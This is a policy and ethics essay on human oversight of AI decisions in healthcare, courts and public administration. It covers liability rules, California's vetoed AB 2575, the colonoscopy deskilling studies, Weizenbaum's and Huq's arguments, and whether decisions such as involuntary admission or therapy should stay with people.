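Nguyen and colleagues suggest making everyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI jointly liable, so that a victim could collect all the damages from any one of them. This would help a patient if one defendant couldn't pay. But a careless reviewer could owe the whole sum, although patients would usually pursue a clinic or developer with more money. For discrimination claims over certain automated decisions, Colorado's 2026 law instead divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed.

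### California's attempt to protect reviewers

California's AB 2575 was a bill to protect health workers who disagree with software. Assemblymember Liz Ortega, who wrote it, told Capitol Weekly that staff face a "double bind" because they get the blame if they follow a wrong output and risk retaliation if they override it. The bill would have stopped employers from punishing workers in direct patient care for overriding software within their scope of practice, and let those workers complain to the state's Labor Commissioner. The March version, summarised in Legilist's *AB 2575* (2026), also declared that employers should not penalise workers who relied in good faith on technology the employer had approved.

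The other part of AB 2575 concerned lawsuits. Defendants in California already can't escape liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously, but they can still argue that a clinician's failure to override the AI was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that breaks the link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. The bill would have ruled out that defence. Another version of the bill, published by CalMatters, covered anyone who had "developed, modified, selected, or deployed" the system, which would include many hospitals.

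The clause wouldn't have made clinicians immune, because a court could still find both the clinician and the developer at fault. The defence is also harder to win than it sounds. A later mistake usually doesn't end liability if it was foreseeable, and a developer can hardly claim it couldn't foresee that a busy reviewer would miss an error. But a patient might need a long court case to establish that, and the bill would have spared her from having to argue it.

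Nurses' and labour unions sponsored the bill. The state's hospital association and chamber of commerce opposed it, as did its medical association, even though the bill was meant to protect clinicians. The California Hospital Association objected that a hospital couldn't act against a worker who overrode the software, even if a patient came to harm. Ortega replied that staff would still have to meet the standard of care, and planned an amendment clarifying that employers could discipline them for other reasons. That distinction is hard to apply, because a hospital may say it dismissed a nurse for poor care when the override was the poor care.

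Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic reports that he objected to the retaliation rules because they would have the Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards, which he considered outside that office's expertise. He didn't mention the clause on superseding causes in his veto message, so his view of it is unknown. His stated objection would not apply to a bill that contained only that clause, since courts already decide such questions. A future bill could also keep the protection against retaliation and have a licensing board judge whether the override was clinically reasonable.

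### Security analysts and chatbot reviewers

AB 2575 covered only direct patient care. It wouldn't have protected a hospital's security analyst who reconnects a server against the program's advice, or a reviewer at OpenAI who decides that a flagged conversation doesn't justify an alert. Both can face the same double bind as a nurse.

A patient harmed by the analyst's mistake would normally have more reason to sue the hospital than the analyst, who is unlikely to be able to pay much. The analyst's greater personal risk is losing her job. The EDPS checklist's protection against reprisals would help her, but the checklist is only guidance, so a hospital doesn't have to follow it.

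California's SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September, lets a child sue over actual harm caused by a violation of its companion chatbot rules, or a parent sue on the child's behalf, according to WilmerHale. The risk of lawsuits gives companies a reason to improve their crisis protocols. It also gives them a reason to blame an employee when a reviewer has read the conversation and decided not to act.

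## Should some decisions stay with people even if AI makes them as well?

Some decisions should probably stay with people, mainly those where the state uses force against someone who can't refuse. The case for this is much weaker when an adult chooses an AI's help for herself and understands what she is choosing.

People who want to keep AI out of a decision often make two claims at once. The first is that AI isn't good enough yet, which evidence can overturn. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic reasoning, while doctors who could consult it scored 76%. The second claim is that the decision belongs to people however accurate AI becomes. How well a model performs doesn't count for or against this claim. A therapist who opposes AI therapy because chatbots mishandle suicidal clients should change her mind if they stop doing so, unless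 she has another reason to object.

Laws and guidelines seldom make clear whether they require human judgment to reduce errors or because people should make some decisions however accurate AI becomes. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that an algorithm's risk score may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU and the US among those that have endorsed a right to have a person review important automated decisions, with final authority over the result. If AI became more accurate than the reviewers, a government that cared only about errors would have reason to drop that right, while one that believed people should decide regardless of accuracy would keep it.

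### Weizenbaum and ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made the classic argument for the second claim in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. The argument grew out of ELIZA, a program he wrote in the mid-1960s. ELIZA searched a typed sentence for keywords and rearranged the words by fixed rules. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist and might answer "I am unhappy" with "How long have you been unhappy?" If it found no keyword, it replied with a stock phrase such as "Please go on."

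The reactions shocked him. Some people sat at the terminal for hours and others refused to let him record their conversations, according to Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza*. Therapists suggested using such programs for automated therapy, as University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a lecture slide, notes. Weizenbaum called the idea of a computer as judge or therapist "a monstrous obscenity". His argument runs roughly as follows:

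1. Some roles require one person to respect, understand and care about another.
2. A computer can imitate these attitudes but does not have them.
3. Putting a computer in such a role therefore removes part of what the role is for, even if the measured results are just as good.

The obvious objection to the third step is that most patients go to therapy to get better, so if a chatbot relieves their depression, the therapist's care may have been only a means to recovery. Weizenbaum's defenders can reply that for some people, being understood is itself the goal. The grieving man may want someone to know what his wife was like. The reaction of Koko's users to machine-written messages supports this reply up to a point, but those users had expected a person. Many of ELIZA's users knew they were typing to a program and confided in it anyway.

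The argument is therefore a reason against passing off a machine as a person or leaving someone with only machines, but it does not show that the state should stop an informed adult from using one.

Weizenbaum did not deny that AI was possible. A University of St Andrews slide, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, summarises a story from his book about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They didn't think a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines as a technical alternative. Critics of AI judges who talk only about error rates take a similar risk, because a developer can respond with a more accurate AI judge.

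### Should a judge be someone who could stand trial?

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, looked for a defence of human judgment that would still hold as machines improved. They start from the idea that citizens of a democracy are equals, and that one equal can judge another only if their roles could be reversed. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft lives under the same law and could face a jury herself, so she judges knowing that she might have been the defendant. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be defendants. An AI can't go to prison or lose its children, so however accurate it is, it judges from outside the community that has to live with its judgments.

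In practice the roles are often hard to reverse. A wealthy judge, for example, is unlikely ever to apply for unemployment benefit. The two authors can answer that the judge, unlike a program, is still bound by the law. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, raises a harder problem. He accepts that role reversal matters when people judge, but thinks it serves other ends, which an AI judge might achieve differently. One such end might be restraint, since jurors who could be tried themselves are wary of convicting on weak evidence. A legislature could require the same caution of an AI judge and check its record, in which case it is unclear what the defendant would lose.

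Decisions about whether to show mercy may be ones that should stay with people. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that role reversal makes mercy possible and that nobody can automate mercy, even in principle. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, explains why. Justice concerns what people deserve, whereas mercy is undeserved, and legal rules can't fully account for it. If a program shortened the sentence of every defendant with a sick child, it would be applying another rule rather than showing mercy.

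In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Huq (2020) doubts that mercy can support such a right, because nobody is entitled to mercy. He also notes that it has become rare even in criminal courts. If nobody is entitled to mercy, a defendant can't demand a human judge in order to receive it, but a legislature could still keep human judges so that its courts can show mercy. However, judges who are free to be lenient may be lenient mostly to people who remind them of themselves.

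The role-reversal argument is most persuasive for criminal punishment. It barely applies to credit scores and doesn't apply to decisions about whether to disconnect a server.

### Who answers for the decision?

Nevada planned to use AI in unemployment appeals to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the tool would analyse the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee would sign the decision or revise it.

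Suppose the woman who lost her job appeals, and the referee signs a refusal. She asks why he didn't believe that her employer had stopped paying her. If he spent five minutes on the file, he may have no view of his own. Those who would reserve the decision for people argue that anyone with the power to harm her owes her reasons, and that a person must be responsible for those reasons, someone she can try to persuade and who will suffer for deciding badly. A program can produce the text but can't take that responsibility. Weizenbaum warned in 1972 that no human would any longer be responsible for a machine's output.

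However, an agency can take responsibility without having a person decide each case, by publishing its error rates, paying compensation and correcting the system. Huq adds that officials' reasoning can be as opaque as a program's, and that a second program may explain an automated decision better than an official could.

The best argument for leaving some decisions to people is that a person can respond to a fact that nobody thought to record. Huq describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. Nobody found the error until one conscientious person looked into the result. But Huq warns against designing a system around her case alone, because reviewers who correct such errors may also introduce new ones.

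Taylor needed someone with the power and time to reopen her case, but she didn't need a person to make every housing decision in Arkansas. The argument therefore supports a right of appeal more than it supports reserving decisions for people. Nevada's design shows that a person can be accountable for a decision without exercising much judgment, as happens if a referee signs whatever he receives.

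### Do people lose their skills?

Bainbridge's warning that supervisors lose skills they don't practise now has some direct evidence from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to spot growths in the bowel and used it on some days but not others. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

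A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed doctors before, during and after their use of AI.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctors** | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced and 7 inexperienced |
| **What counted as a find** | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
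| **When researchers tested unaided skill** | While doctors still used AI on other days | After doctors had stopped using AI |
| **Rate before AI** | 28.4% | 28.3% (experienced), 31.9% (inexperienced) |
| **Unaided rate afterwards** | 22.4% | 27.2% (experienced), 36.3% (inexperienced) |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Even a temporary effect would matter if a hospital's software failed, because its doctors would have to work unaided at once, while they were still in the habit of relying on it.

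The Polish result may have other causes. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, though the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload may have contributed. The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Some inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase, and the trial does not rule out a modest loss of skill among the experienced ones. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady.

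Psychologists have begun to apply the Polish finding to their own work. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* warns that diagnostic aids could make mental health clinicians less vigilant too. This is plausible, but working out why a patient has stopped sleeping is a very different skill from spotting a growth on a screen, and the colonoscopy studies can't show how quickly clinicians would lose it.

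If AI erodes skills, the loss matters only where those skills are still needed. Hospitals need people who can take over in an outage, recognise a case unlike anything in the AI's training data and notice when a new version has got worse. These are good reasons to keep people in practice, but people need to handle only some of the cases to stay in practice.

When clinicians work without AI to keep up their skills, some patients get worse care. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. If a clinic with 1,000 patients turned such a system off for a fifth of them, it would miss adenomas in about 29 more people. Practising on a simulator or old recordings would avoid this harm, if it preserved the skill equally well.

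### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq examines whether people should have a right to a human decision when the state grants them a benefit or uses coercion against them. He considers four possible grounds and rejects each as a general basis for the right.

| Ground for the right | Huq's answer |
|---|---|
| **People decide more accurately** | Where there is plenty of data to learn from, machines often make fewer errors |
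| **People want to take part and give their reasons** | A hurried official may humiliate them, and human review can add errors |
| **Everyone deserves individual treatment** | Machines can use individual evidence, and people generalise too |
| **Human decisions protect society at large** | Audits and direct limits on power would work better than a right that individuals must claim |

Huq's evidence on errors comes mostly from criminal justice. Several studies found that when professionals overrode a statistical prediction of reoffending, they made it less accurate. From 2005 the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm. Differences in sentencing between judges then grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled.

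Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the system would have to avoid flawed training data and meet the industry's usual standards of performance. He admits that more work is needed on what privacy, equality and due process would require of the system.

Huq also accepts that machines are unsuitable for some decisions, including those with an ethical element, and in 2020 he saw no prospect of that changing in the foreseeable future. But he presents this as a technical limit, so it is a form of the claim that AI isn't good enough yet. Language models now discuss ethical questions at length, and someone who shares his view would have to ask whether they do it well enough.

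He argues against an individual right to a human judge. A legislature could agree and still decide to employ human judges, much as it can fund public libraries without a right to borrow books.

### What reserving a decision costs

If an AI makes fewer mistakes than people do, reserving the decision for people harms whoever suffers the extra mistakes. Huq cites a study of domestic violence cases which estimated that a statistical forecast could cut the share of released defendants who were arrested again from 20% to 10%. For every 1,000 people released, that would mean 100 fewer repeat offenders, many of whom would have attacked someone.

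People who want to reserve some decisions for humans can answer that accurate predictions don't determine how much risk to accept. A court could prevent almost all repeat violence by releasing nobody, so it must weigh a defendant's freedom against other people's safety, which is a moral judgment. But people could make that judgment once, by setting the level of risk that justifies detention, and let an AI apply it. Those who want humans to decide each case as well would then need a reason other than accuracy.

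Reserving therapy for human therapists also leaves some patients without help, because many wait a long time for an appointment. Critics of AI therapy fear that cheap chatbots will give governments an excuse not to train more therapists. That could happen, but banning AI therapy wouldn't increase the number of therapists either, and patients who never agreed to it would go without help to keep pressure on governments.

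Human discretion can also be unfair in itself. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that automated decisions can make people freer and more equal by ending their dependence on an official's will. A benefit claimant who knows that the program treats everyone alike doesn't need to flatter an official. But somebody designs the program, and if it is biased, it can harm everyone in the country rather than only the people one official deals with. However, an auditor can test a program on a million invented claimants, which is impossible with an official.

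Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to the common argument that machines will improve on human judgment because human judgment is deeply flawed. They write that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. Machines may also inherit human flaws. Center for Justice Innovation's *Sympathy for the Robots* (2026) argues that therapy chatbots reproduce harmful patterns that human practitioners created. If so, neither replacing therapists with chatbots nor banning the chatbots would end those patterns.

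Reserving a decision for people makes sense only where someone has time to make it. In cyber defence, some attacks finish before anyone can read the alert, so if only a person could order containment, those attacks would not be contained. Approving some actions in advance helps, but the program still decides whether to take them on a particular server.

### A patient who prefers an AI therapist

Suppose a woman with bulimia can see a good human therapist next week at no cost. She would rather use an AI system that has done equally well in trials, because she has never managed to describe her binges to another person.

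Others share her preference. Huq mentions users of Woebot, an early therapy chatbot, who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. He also argues that a machine can better protect people's dignity, since it spares them from showing their flaws to a powerful stranger. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) draws its warning from Weizenbaum, whose colleagues asked to be alone with his chatbot ELIZA so they could share intimate secrets.

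A follower of Weizenbaum would say that she needs another person to hear her secret and not recoil, and that she is avoiding this. That may be true, in which case patients with human therapists should recover better or relapse less, and a long enough trial could detect the difference. If such trials found no difference, the objection would rest on an ideal of human relationships that she is free not to share.

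The other arguments hardly apply. Nobody is judging her, so the role reversal argument is irrelevant. The company can answer for its product, and therapists have plenty of other patients to practise on.

The opposing principle is that adults may take risks that fall mainly on themselves. She could lawfully refuse treatment or rely on a self-help book. Her choice deserves less weight if she doesn't know the risks, such as harmful advice about dieting, or if the company designs the system to keep her paying. These problems justify safety tests, honest marketing and an easy way to switch to a person, but not a ban like Illinois's, which removes her choice by barring companies from offering such a service.

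Her position would change if she became so ill that doctors considered treating her against her will.

### An AI that recommends involuntary admission

Most legal systems allow psychiatrists to keep some patients in hospital without their consent. In England this normally requires recommendations from two doctors and an application by a specially trained professional, often a social worker. The patient can appeal to a tribunal.

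The table compares a psychiatrist with an AI in deciding whom to admit from a hypothetical group of 1,000 people in crisis, 50 of whom will seriously harm themselves unless a hospital admits them. The AI catches more of the 50 and detains fewer of the other 950. The last row assumes that the psychiatrist's and the AI's mistakes are independent.

| Who decides | Rightly admitted | Missed | Needlessly admitted |
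|---|---|---|---|
| **Psychiatrist alone** | 30 | 20 | 190 |
| **AI alone** | 40 | 10 | 95 |
| **Admission only if both agree** | 24 | 26 | 19 |

Ignoring the AI would be hard to defend, since the psychiatrist alone needlessly detains twice as many people as the AI and misses twice as many who are in danger. The remaining options are to use the AI alone or to detain people only when the psychiatrist agrees with it. Requiring agreement spares 76 people a needless admission, but 16 more come to harm. Someone who would accept five needless admissions to prevent one serious injury or death should prefer the AI alone. In practice, the AI and the psychiatrist would often make the same mistakes, so the difference between the two options would be smaller. Raising the AI's threshold for detention might also spare as many people without involving a psychiatrist.

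These figures also depend on information that a hospital wouldn't have. When a hospital admits someone who then stays safe, nobody can tell whether the admission saved her or was unnecessary. Claims that an AI is more accurate at this task therefore need closer scrutiny than claims about reading scans, where a biopsy can show whether the reading was correct.

The common objection that nobody should lose their liberty because of statistics about others is weak when AI is used to decide on involuntary admission. Huq, drawing on other philosophers' work, distinguishes using statistical evidence to blame someone for a past act from using it to make a prediction. Suppose a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, in another room, can reasonably guess that the screen is blue now, but a friend who sees it has evidence that would have changed if the screen had. The friend's kind of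 evidence matters for blame, because punishment deters only if it depends on what the person did. Involuntary admission is based on a prediction and blames nobody, so Huq's reasoning would allow statistical evidence.

The argument from role reversal is stronger. A psychiatrist who signs an order for involuntary admission could become ill herself and be subject to the same law. She also has to meet the patient in person, and he may tell her that his sister has offered to stay with him for the week. That could make admission unnecessary, and a person who must hear him out before locking him up is more likely to learn it.

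Huq observes that full automation makes state power easier to use, and that a human role may restrain it. His example is armed drones. Similarly, a hospital will detain people sparingly if each detention takes two doctors an afternoon. If it takes only a click, a nervous manager may lower the threshold after every tragedy, and needless admissions will rise even though the AI is as accurate as before.

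Together these reasons favour letting only a person order the admission, and requiring the hospital to get a second psychiatrist's opinion to hold the patient if the AI rates his risk as low. Under this rule, some people will come to harm whom the AI alone would have saved. With 16 such people in 1,000 and 76 needless detentions avoided, the rule is defensible. If the AI improved until it detained almost nobody needlessly, those 76 would shrink towards zero, and supporters of the rule would have to defend it to bereaved families on principle alone.

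### Where the public wants a human

Surveys suggest that people object to AI much more in some roles than in others. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about three quarters of Americans thought AI should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather. About as many thought it should play no role in advising people about their faith, and two thirds thought the same about judging whether two people could fall in love.

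People also distinguish between preparing a decision and making it. When Pew asked about hiring in 2022, 71% of Americans opposed letting AI make the final decision, but only 41% opposed letting it review applications.

The patient with bulimia is in a minority. In another Pew survey from December 2022, 79% of Americans said they wouldn't want to use an AI chatbot if they were seeking mental health support. Nearly half thought such chatbots should be available only to people who were also seeing a therapist, and 28% thought they shouldn't be available at all. The survey took place just after ChatGPT's release, when few people had tried it. Many people have since turned to chatbots for support, so people's stated reluctance may not predict whether they use them.

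Courts are a more stable case so far. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat mentions research on a "human-AI fairness gap", in which people see human judges as fairer than AI ones. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia measured the gap in experiments with about 6,000 Americans. It narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could understand. Some of the preference for human judges may therefore come from wanting to be heard.

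Following public preference can lead to worse results. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding dangerous water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human decisions and found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Preferences can also change. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may in time call for AI to make government decisions. Public opinion is a good reason not to impose AI judges on people who would regard their verdicts as illegitimate, but it does not justify letting a majority decide whether someone else's therapist is a human or an AI.

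### Who should carry the burden of proof?

A natural compromise is to leave a decision to people for now and reconsider later. This suits those who doubt that AI is accurate enough, because better evidence can justify handing the decision to AI. But those who believe in role reversal, the idea that whoever judges others should be open to judgment too, would see no reason to do so while machines can't stand trial.

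A rule that temporarily reserves a decision for people can easily become permanent if it prevents the research that would end it. The Illinois therapy law could have this effect because it has no exemption for research. A rule meant to be temporary should allow research trials, state what result would end it, and expire unless the legislature renews it.

Automation can also be hard to reverse. Crootof (2019), in *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, warns that translating legal rules into software makes them more permanent and makes it harder for the law to develop. A court that had dismissed its clerks and let its judges' skills fade would also struggle to return to human decision-making. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't settle which side should have to prove its case, because delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies while regulators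 wait for evidence.

Ben Green would place the burden of proof on any agency that wants to use an algorithm. That is right when the agency has power over people who can't opt out. A hospital that wants an AI to order involuntary admissions should have to show that it improves results for patients like those it would detain, and that they can contest its decisions. But if the state wants to stop adults from choosing an AI therapist, the state should have to show that the therapist is dangerous or that people don't understand what they are choosing. Disconnecting a server doesn't take away anyone's liberty or choice in the same way, so a security team can compare the costs.

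The standard of proof matters as much as who has to meet it. Requiring that an AI never make a serious mistake would keep the decision with people forever, because no psychiatrist could meet that standard either. It would be fairer to compare the AI with the people who make the decision now, on the same cases. Few hospitals know how often their psychiatrists admit someone unnecessarily, so most would have to measure that first.
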